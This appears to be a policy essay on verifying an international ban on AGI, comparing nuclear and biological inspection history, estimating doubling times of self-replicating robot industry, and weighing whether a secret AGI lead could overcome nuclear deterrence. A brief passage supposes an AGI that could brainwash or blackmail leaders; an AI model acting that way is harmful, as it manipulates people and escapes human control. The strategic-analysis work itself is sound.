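Timing is difficult to predict even when analysts understand a country well. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. It reports that British intelligence predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a device five years and four months later. The British had promised ministers six months' warning of a test, but added that India could prepare a simple demonstration in secret. Ministers received no warning. The study also found that more information about intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate.

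Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections were associated with more accurate intelligence estimates, even where inspectors checked only declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. Miller found that a civil nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected. A ban that put inspectors in declared data centres might have the same effect. But Bollfrass also found that estimates of larger and more complex programmes contained more errors, and this could also apply to estimates of AI work in the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries in the world.

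### Programmes missing from the list

The table leaves out any programme that nobody has found, so the 10 percent estimate is probably too high. If two more programmes had each gone undiscovered for 20 years and were still secret, the rate would be five discoveries in 90 years of secrecy, or less than 6 percent a year. Iraq's magnets could also have stayed hidden for several more years if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

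Finished nuclear weapons are less likely to be missing from the record, since a government that wants to deter its enemies has to let them know it has weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. As far as anyone knows, none acquired a weapon while still a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. So nuclear programmes often stayed hidden for years, but not long enough to finish. The Soviet biological programme, however, produced weapons before anyone could prove it existed.

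The list also leaves out governments that considered cheating but gave up because they expected to be caught. Deterring them is the best result verification can have, but it leaves few records, so an absence of known violations is hard to interpret. Since the late 1990s, many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Baker knows of no state that built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant under such a protocol, although the IAEA did catch Iran doing some undeclared nuclear work. Either the protocol deters violators or they have hidden well, and Baker calls it nearly untested against secret sites.

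### Nuclear material, germs and chips

Baker is nevertheless hopeful about AI, because the strongest verification system for each of the main types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. States have told the IAEA where their civil nuclear plants are, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. States should find it no harder to tell inspectors where their data centres are. Baker estimates that AI inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less.

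His comparison is strongest for declared sites. For the most sensitive nuclear material, the IAEA plans its checks to give a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, and no state is known to have tried to divert enough for a bomb from a site under full safeguards. Violators built undeclared sites instead. The IAEA has no equally reliable way to find those sites itself and depends on tips from national intelligence services.

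How easily inspectors can find hidden sites depends on what the violator has to hide. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and obtaining them is the hardest part of making a bomb. Biological weapons need no comparable material. As Daley points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. He considers large AI computing sites easier to recognise than biological plants but harder than missile silos. Their specialised chips and heavy power use help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips use about 130 megawatts. But chips give off no radiation and, like fermenters, also have legal uses.

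Iraq hid both nuclear and biological weapons programmes from inspectors working under the same ceasefire terms, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The inspectors exposed the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium within a few months of starting work, but they needed more than four years, until July 1995, to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological agents. Some of the best evidence came from import records, which showed that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. A large AI project ought to be easier to trace through its purchases, because it needs more specialised equipment from fewer suppliers.

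Power and cooling are less certain to expose a site. The magnets at Iraq's Tarmiya plant used a lot of electricity, but buried cables carried it in. Syria disguised its reactor's cooling in much the same way. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state might power a hidden data centre with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers, some of which produce more than 100 megawatts.

More recent papers are less optimistic than Baker's. Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace and research needs relatively few of them. This largely doesn't contradict Baker, whose argument covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, not a violator who needs only a small cluster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)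 adds a problem with verifying capability. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell one missile type from another by measuring neutrons, and trained experts could check the result, but no such measurement can establish what an AI system is capable of. This matters more for a ban that sets a ceiling on capability, as Plan A does, than for one based on counting chips and computation.

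Discovery would also achieve less against a secret AI project. Inspectors could crush Iraq's magnets, and Israel could bomb Syria's reactor, because each programme depended on a large object in a known place. A trained model is a file that can be copied, and Daley warns that verification which detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Because a model needs chips to run, seizing them would still limit how many copies a violator could run, but it would not undo the training. To prevent a violator from obtaining the model, inspectors would have to detect the project before training ends.

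The rules for AI could be stricter than those the four violators broke. The biological convention provided no inspections. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early NPT to "a white picket fence", and in the 1980s inspectors at Tuwaitha had little practical chance of entering the building next door. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask to take samples almost anywhere in a country and can visit many nuclear-related sites at 24 hours' notice. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty borrows provisions from several older agreements, including a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites, and adds protection and asylum for informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the design of data centres, as the IAEA does for nuclear plants, which could reveal hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

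Nuclear inspection became this strict only after it had failed. The IAEA began applying its standard agreements in the early 1970s, and only the shock of Iraq's near success led to the Additional Protocol in 1997. The strongest nuclear systems in Baker's review all replaced weaker ones. If a hidden AI project needed only five years, the parties to a ban would not have that long to learn from their mistakes. Baker therefore recommends setting up a limited system early, with gaps that governments could close quickly once they had the political will.

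## Whether self-replicating production could outgrow conventional arms industries

An AGI running on hidden chips could design better weapons, but its owners would still have to build them. An ordinary arms industry needs workers, machines and parts, and a government that wants to double output needs more of each. Factories can make more machines and parts within months or years, but raising and training a worker takes about two decades. In self-replicating production, robots and factories make more robots and factories with little or no human labour. If AI could control robots well enough to make this possible, the size of the population would no longer limit output.

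A self-replicating industry grows in proportion to its size, so its doubling time stays constant as long as it has enough energy and materials. Ten doublings make it about 1,000 times as large, and twenty about a million times. The fourth step of the objection assumes that, with this kind of growth, a violator could start with a small robot industry and soon outproduce all its rivals.

### From von Neumann to AGI

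In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself. His imaginary machine had a constructor that could build whatever its instructions described, a device for copying the instructions, and a controller. It used the instructions both as a plan for building the new machine and as a text to copy into it. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in much the same way. In separate work on economics, von Neumann also calculated how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. The most detailed recent estimates use that method.

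Engineers at a NASA summer study in 1980 outlined a self-replicating factory for the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would use sunlight and lunar soil to build a copy of itself in a year. If every copy did the same, there would be about 1,000 factories after ten years. The engineers thought Earth might still have to supply the parts that were hardest to make, such as computer chips and precision bearings. An industry that has to import a single essential part can grow only as fast as the supply of that part.

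K. Eric Drexler imagined much smaller machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His "assemblers" would build objects, including more assemblers, by placing molecules one at a time. If one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. Drexler warned that the first state to have them could build a decisive military force at unprecedented speed. Anissimov's *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry* quotes a history of the field by Ed Regis, in which Drexler reasons that if somebody was going to develop the technology anyway, a democracy had to do it first. People who want to race to AGI now argue the same way. Nobody has built an assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley doubted that anyone could.

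Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), one of the earliest texts to use the term AGI, extended the warning to any military production system that AGI had fully automated. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but Gubrud thought that self-replicating factories would make a confrontation between equals unstable, because each side would fear being the second to start a build-up. He concluded that states needed an integrated international security system. The speed of self-replication, which he treated as a reason for international control, later became an objection to a ban.

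### How a lead grows

Suppose that a producer starts with a fraction f of its rival's capacity, and that the rival's capacity stays constant. With a doubling time T, the producer draws level after

T × log₂(1/f).

If f is 1/1000, this takes about ten doublings, or ten years if T is one year and ten weeks if T is one week.

The rival may start building self-replicating factories too. If it begins from the same size but a time G later, and grows equally fast, the leader stays ahead by a factor of

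2^(G/T).

| Doubling time (T) | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | about 4,000 | about 17 million |

A lead of a given length can be minor or overwhelming, depending on how many times production doubles during it. The leader would run out of land and energy before reaching the largest figures.

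The formula assumes that both sides start with industries of the same size. If the rival starts with an industry S times as large, the leader's advantage shrinks by a factor of S. For example, a violator that secretly built a small robot industry may be five doublings ahead, but a rival that can openly start with 32 times as many robot factories as the violator started with would cancel this lead at once.

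Growth rates may differ as well. The ninefold gap in *Introducing Plan A* comes from one economy growing faster than the other, with no head start. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance, since they might have an advantage in building up industry. If the leader's industry doubles every two years, a rival that starts at the same size two years later but doubles every year will catch up four years after the leader began.

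### Estimates of the doubling time

Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of AGI. In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), he and Rose Hadshar described three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, which makes inexperienced people much more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories begin to copy themselves. Eventually, atomically precise manufacturing of the kind Drexler imagined replaces ordinary factories. They estimated that robot factories using present technology would double about once a year at first and grow faster later. Davidson and MacAskill's podcast also covers the case for doubling times of a week.

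Binder (2026) gives the most detailed calculations in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* and a longer series of posts. Binder works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He starts with US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and data on the machines and buildings they use. He removes the workers, adds the robots and chips that would replace them, and uses von Neumann's method to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could produce more of itself.

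Suppose that a factory and its robots cost 100 to build and that each year, after paying for materials and repairs, they produce 56 worth of the goods needed to build another factory. If all of this output goes continuously into building more factories and robots, the industry grows at a rate of 0.56 a year and doubles in ln 2/0.56 years, or about 15 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives this rate for American production methods of 2017. If the machines ran day and night, the doubling time would be about 10 months.

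Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. The cost of robots hardly affects the result. A $30,000 robot that worked 24 hours a day in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would still double in just over two years.

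Engineers designed present production methods around human workers, so an automated economy could improve on them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder removes the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that robots would not need, which by itself brings the doubling time to about nine months. He then assumes better management, cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and a return to some older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage once robots made labour cheap. Together these changes give a doubling time of four to eight months.

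The evidence for doubling times of weeks is weaker. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* describes a solar power system built to last one year instead of 25, and calculates that it could double in ten days to a month, even after accounting for the factories that make it and transport delays. But the design needs solar cells that nobody yet mass-produces, and it covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could take longer because their supply chains are more complicated. A reader with a cruder model of a self-copying machine shop got a doubling time of five weeks by making everything five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster on a small scale.

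The other source of such short estimates is biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that this proves physical things can multiply so quickly, but treats it as weak evidence about what AI could build. Algae double in hours but can't generate electricity or hold up a bridge. Binder's was the only public work Epoch AI knew of that had estimated how quickly AI workers could develop a specific technology of this kind.

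Binder's estimate of yearly doubling is better supported because it uses machines that already exist, but it is also a calculation of what is physically possible. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analysis included very little about how likely such growth was. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments on both sides, concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* also predicts faster growth, but by orders of magnitude less.

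According to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, humanity's doubling time fell from a quarter of a million years among foragers to about a thousand years with farming, and to 15 years with industry. A further fall to one year would be a proportionally smaller change than either. But two changes are too few to establish a pattern, and farming and industry each took many generations to spread.

Economists also point to tasks that machines can't do. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, argues that such "weak links" would tame a growth explosion because the slowest part of production holds back the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, so production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of people. A small secret industry could easily find workers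 in a large country, but every additional worker would be another potential informant.

### What past build-ups achieved

Human workers have expanded some industries about as fast as Binder thinks robots could. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which a war suddenly raised demand. The table converts their annual growth factors into doubling times.

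| Product | Annual output multiplied by | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.32 | 30 months |

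None of these industries was self-replicating. American car makers switched to tanks and aircraft, and arms production stopped growing once they had converted the available factories and the military had what it needed. Total American industrial output only a little more than doubled between 1939 and 1943, even though millions of unemployed people were available for work. Similarly, Chinese production of electric and plug-in hybrid cars rose from about 1.4 million in 2020 to nearly 13 million in 2024, doubling every 15 months, while China's total industrial output has been growing by about 6 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 12 years.

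A rival without AGI could also carry out such a build-up. The parity formula holds the rival's output constant, but an alarmed government would expand its arms industry. If it matched the growth of American fighter production for three years, its output would rise 22-fold. A violator whose output doubled every year would grow only eightfold in that time and fall further behind. But conversion can't continue for long, so it would only delay a self-replicating industry.

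The violator would not reach Binder's maximum rate immediately either, because a national economy produces many consumer goods and too few of the machine tools and metals needed for rapid growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the change from today's American economy without letting living standards fall. Binder uses electricity as a measure of the economy's overall size because it is needed everywhere and power stations take a lot of capital. In the model, electricity doubles in about four years and then again in about two more.

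This slow start reduces the value of a head start. Binder says that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. But if two similar countries followed his transition two years apart, then six years after the leader started, its economy would be four times its original size and the other country's would be twice its original size. The leader would have only twice the production at that point, and would approach a fourfold advantage later.

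Robots would be scarce at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, so AI managers and robot builders might do better. Denain and Rivière also assume that manufacturers worldwide take part openly, whereas a secret programme would have access to only a small share of those manufacturers' suppliers.

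### What would run short

Energy is the slowest part of Binder's economy to expand. Oil would be a problem early on, because building four times today's capital would use up most of what remains. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning so much would be disastrous for the climate. At present costs, an economy running on solar or nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double, so a violator in a hurry might burn the coal anyway. Energy would also limit the economy's eventual size. Part 4 estimates that its solar power system would produce 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the world's land. That is about 330 times present power use, or only eight or nine doublings. A leader that reached such a limit would stop growing, and a rival could then catch up if the leader had not taken the rival's land.

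Minerals would constrain growth less. Binder finds that growth would slow only slightly even if copper and nickel took two to three times as much equipment to extract, because mining accounts for about 1 percent of output. The short-lived solar panels in his analysis would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of the world's power supply, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

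Readers of Part 1 disagreed most about chips. One thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle, because the factories are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital and that an industry can compensate for long building times by starting more factories, though he had not investigated the question in detail. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to produce in bulk.

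A ban would make this problem worse for a violator. Binder assumes that chip production grows along with everything else, but inspectors would be watching the chip factories. At the middle estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents could run about 200,000 AGIs at human speed. If each AGI controlled one robot, the violator could run only 200,000 robots, fewer than the industrial robot arms the world makes in a year. Ten million robots would need 25 million H100-equivalents. The violator could reduce the computing power each robot needs by training small, specialised programs for routine work. At the lowest estimate of computing needs, its hidden chips could control 20 million robots. Otherwise it would have to make advanced chips in secret, and Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could hide a factory for those today.

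Precision reducers are the scarcest mechanical parts. These gears let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and a humanoid robot has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and a surge in demand could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. The shortage would slow the first few doublings and then ease.

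Construction time is harder to overcome because it limits growth however productive the machines are. Suppose that each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, but that the new capital starts work only after a delay τ. The growth rate λ then satisfies

λ = a × e^(−λτ),

and the doubling time is ln 2/λ.

| Doubling time with no delay | With a 1-month delay | With a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
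| 10 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 months |
| 2 days | 12 days | 6 weeks |

A six-month delay makes little difference to an industry that doubles every 10 months, but it rules out weekly doubling for any plausible machine. Tesla began trial production in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months achievable for factories in China, where 10 to 12 is usual, while most Western countries need two years or more. Robots working day and night could build faster, and because materials arrive throughout construction, the average delay is only about half the building time. But weekly doubling would require equipment to be ready within days of its parts being made. Ordinary factories take far longer, so the shortest estimates of doubling time rely on very simple machines or on nanotechnology.

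A doubling time of about a year seems physically possible with present technology, after several years of slower growth. Doubling in four to eight months would require many improvements to work together. Anything much shorter would require technology that nobody has demonstrated.

### From factories to armed forces

A state whose weapons production catches up with its rival's still has a smaller arsenal. If an industry's output doubles in time T, its total output to date is T/ln 2, or 1.44T, times its current annual output. A violator with a one-year doubling time would therefore have less than 18 months' worth of weapons when it reached parity in production, while its rival might have 20 years' worth. If weapons remained the same share of its output, it would need almost four more years to match the rival's stock, or about seven more months if its doubling time were one month. This comparison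 treats old and new weapons as equal, so it understates the violator's strength if AGI has made the old ones obsolete.

Building weapons also slows growth, because the same steel and robots could have gone into factories. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year. According to the mathematics in Part 2, a planner who wants as much of any product as possible by a distant date should build factories first and switch to the product near the end. A violator following that plan would make few weapons for years, which would help it hide its military purpose but leave it poorly armed if a rival attacked before the switch.

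Human forces would take longer still, since a fighter pilot needs years of training. AI might largely remove this delay, because a violator could copy one trained control program into a million drones. Simple weapons can also be made in basic workshops. Producers of the small drones used in Ukraine reached more than 2 million a year without starting from conventional factories. But ships and submarines take years to build, and a new force needs bases, maintenance, secure communications and commanders who know what it can do. The violator would learn little from secret tests about how an enemy would jam or deceive its machines. Even overwhelming conventional forces might not overcome nuclear deterrence.

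### How long a build-up could stay hidden

Suppose a violator's production capacity doubles in time T while its rivals' capacity stays constant. If the rivals notice its growth when it has a fraction v of their capacity, they have T × log₂(1/v) to respond before it overtakes them.

| Noticed at | Doublings left | T = 1 year | T = 6 months | T = 1 month | T = 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 of parity | 10 | 10 years | 5 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |
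| 1/32 of parity | 5 | 5 years | 2½ years | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 1/4 of parity | 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 2 months | 2 weeks |

Industry on this scale is hard to hide. The United States uses about 500,000 MW of electricity on average. A robot industry with 1/32 of American capacity would use about 16,000 MW if it needed as much power per unit of capacity, which is the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. At a thousandth of American capacity, it would still use 500 MW, 50 times the power of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably identify. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with a combined floor space of 10 square kilometres.

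Investing less would keep the industry inconspicuous for longer without delaying its growth much. In a simplified model in Part 2, investors put a fixed share of national output into a self-replicating sector that also reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the existing economy after about five years if they invest 13 percent, which is about what the United States now spends on physical capital, and after about 12 years if they invest 0.1 percent. In an economy the size of the United States, 0.1 percent is roughly $30 billion a year, which a large state could hide in its budget. But the sector would pass 1/32 of the economy roughly six years before matching it, and would already be very large.

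Rivals might see the factories without realising that an AGI controlled them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows narrow AI, so industrial robots would stay legal. A state could build them openly, employ people alongside them, and later hand the work to a secret AGI. The most visible part of the build-up would then be over before the violation began. Rapid growth alone would be weak evidence of a secret AGI, since China's production of electric and plug-in hybrid cars doubled every 15 months with human workers. To detect the violation, rivals would have to notice that factories were expanding without hiring, or that their robots had become far more capable. Plan A's rule confining AI-driven growth to monitored zones would help, because a large automated factory anywhere else would be suspicious.

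Once rivals understood what was happening, they could build a robot industry of their own. Suppose it takes them a time A to obtain AGI, after which they devote a share s of their capacity to self-replicating production. By then the violator's industry would be larger than theirs by a factor of

(v/s) × 2^(A/T).

If v is 1/32 and s is 1/8, the violator is ahead only if A is longer than two doubling times. Its rivals would have two years to obtain AGI if the doubling time were one year, but only two months if it were one month. In practice they would have less time, because A also includes the months needed to convert ordinary factories. The rivals would start far below AGI under the MIRI draft, but under Plan A they would have expert-level AI from the mid-2030s, so A would be little more than the conversion time.

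## Whether the lead would be decisive

Even with factories that build more factories, a violator would probably need years to outproduce its rivals. It might hope to prevail sooner by using its AGI for work that needs little new industry, such as breaking into computer networks or designing weapons. Either way, it would eventually face states that can destroy its cities with nuclear weapons.

### First, far ahead and in control

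People who call AGI decisive often treat three claims as one: that one state would build it first, that this state would then be far ahead of the others, and that it could impose its will on them. A state can be first without being far ahead. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, which leaves little time to build anything before the other side catches up. Even a large lead may not let a state impose its will. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output. Yet they have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

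*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, treats the three claims as one. In its model, a state with an AGI it can control dominates everyone else in every field. Nobody can retaliate, so the cost of a possible disaster has no effect on the decision to go ahead. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. If π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of attempting it, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

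(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With D = 1,000 and I = 1, the prize must exceed 112 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 11 if the chance is 99 percent. The worse the retaliation would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it attacks. The model removes this restraint by assuming that rivals cannot retaliate against a state with AGI. If they could, the formula would apply to that state too.

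A ban makes the first two claims more plausible, because everyone except the violator has stopped developing AI. It supports the third much less, because other states would still have their nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effect of AGI on international relations is very hard to predict, because it depends on how the technology develops and how societies respond.

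### Power without new factories

A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents might run about 40,000 AGIs. That would be a small workforce, but few governments have ever had that many first-rate hackers, engineers or strategists.

Cyber operations suit a hidden project best because they need little besides computers. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" (The Washington Times, 2025). He meant an attack that would leave the victim unable to retaliate by cyber means, but the victim would still have its missiles. AI is already good at finding software flaws, and *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. But Pimpale thinks it unlikely that AI could hack a nuclear power's warning systems outright. He expects attackers to use such flaws to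 confuse the defenders or delay their decisions.

An attacker also has to enter the network, stay hidden there and know that the attack will work when launched. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges at Natanz, reportedly tested it on similar machines first. Iran replaced the centrifuges. Nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's nuclear command network in this way. Winter-Levy points out that a test could look like the start of a war, and that a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

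James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that damage to command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or a change of government. But he thinks a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's sensors and communications could greatly strengthen conventional forces for a while. Under a ban, only the violator would have this ability. The violator might therefore win a local war this way, or steal money and secrets on a large scale, but it could not disarm a nuclear power by hacking alone.

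AGIs could also design better drones, missiles and sensors inside a data centre, but people would still have to test prototypes, build production lines and train military units. Fearon stresses that this takes thousands of small decisions, many of them disputed within the organisations involved. A modest lead in weapons can still win territory from an opponent without nuclear arms, as when early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Biological and chemical weapons need less industry, and Fearon worries that AGI would let more states and groups acquire them. But they would only give a violator another way to kill a rival's population, without stopping the rival from retaliating.

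Strategic planning needs even less, only some chips and a leader willing to take the AI's advice. AI has long beaten the best human players at chess and Go, where the rules are fixed and a program can practise millions of times. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players also negotiate. But nobody can practise a war between nuclear powers, and Fearon notes that no computer can reliably forecast unique events with many hidden causes. He adds that a general can make his choice of plan unpredictable by tossing a coin. Better plans would also help a state with strong forces more than one that had yet to build them.

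Persuasion is easier to test, because a violator could run thousands of small campaigns online and keep the ones that worked, and few people would suspect an AGI. Fearon counts mass subversion among the most worrying effects of AGI, because campaigns that spread distrust make it harder for a society to act together. He thinks this is already happening without much help from AI. But a divided country does not necessarily obey a foreign government. Winter-Levy says that sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed states.

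An AGI that could brainwash or blackmail any leader would be far more dangerous, and Fearon says he doesn't know what anyone could do about it. He adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. Nobody has yet shown that an AGI could control leaders this way.

### What a disarming strike would take

Goldstein and Salib argued in a 2025 Lawfare article that nuclear deterrence is the most important element of the race, more so than AGI. To dictate to a nuclear-armed rival on the matters it cares about most, a violator would have to eliminate the rival's second-strike capability, the nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The violator could try to destroy all the weapons at once, prevent the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. A realistic plan would combine all three.

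Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so searchers mostly have to listen. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI might combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes on the surface. Finding most submarines would not be enough, since just one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges and netting or in tunnels. Finding these trucks is an easier task for AI, because satellites and radio intercepts already yield more data than human analysts can examine. By narrowing down where each truck might be, AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bombard. The defender can respond with decoys, more netting or faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI.

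An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one target can be much less likely to destroy them all. Suppose a state has 4 submarines at sea and 50 trucks on the move, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 58 percent chance of destroying all 54.

Cutting off the rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead.

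The attacker's last defence against retaliation is to intercept the warheads that survive its first strike. If 200 survive and it intercepts 95 percent of them, ten still arrive, and each can destroy much of a city. The table shows how effective the defence would have to be.

| Surviving warheads | Share intercepted | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 10 | under 0.01% |
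| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Against 200 warheads, they would stop about 24. At that accuracy, stopping 95 percent of the warheads would take four interceptors for each, or 800 in total. If each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the total would be 8,800.

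### Whether AI could make such a strike possible

Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could be decisive by the mid-2030s. In his view, the obstacles have always been cost and scale, and AI that does most of the engineering would make satellites, missiles and interceptors much cheaper. The leading state could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

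He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, when Russia and China keep their trucks in garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, but leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare.

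Pimpale's evidence about costs is weaker than his conclusion. The two American rocket companies whose accounts he cites spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by 70 to 80 percent. He argues that much of that cost is engineering labour too. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

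Pimpale also compares what each side pays to counter the other. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so missile defence is uneconomical until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would only make the prices equal. Decoys could make defence more expensive than attack again. If each object required four interceptors, stopping a missile with one warhead and ten decoys would take 44 interceptors, costing $4.4 million.

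Fearon doubts that AGI could give any leader enough confidence to attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together on the first attempt, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. A state that feared such an attack could hide weapons on the seabed, put its submarines in large lakes, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, where missile defence would not help. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining all the sensor data may be a problem no computer can solve. Winter-Levy does not go that far, but he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, also expect deterrence to survive. They cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

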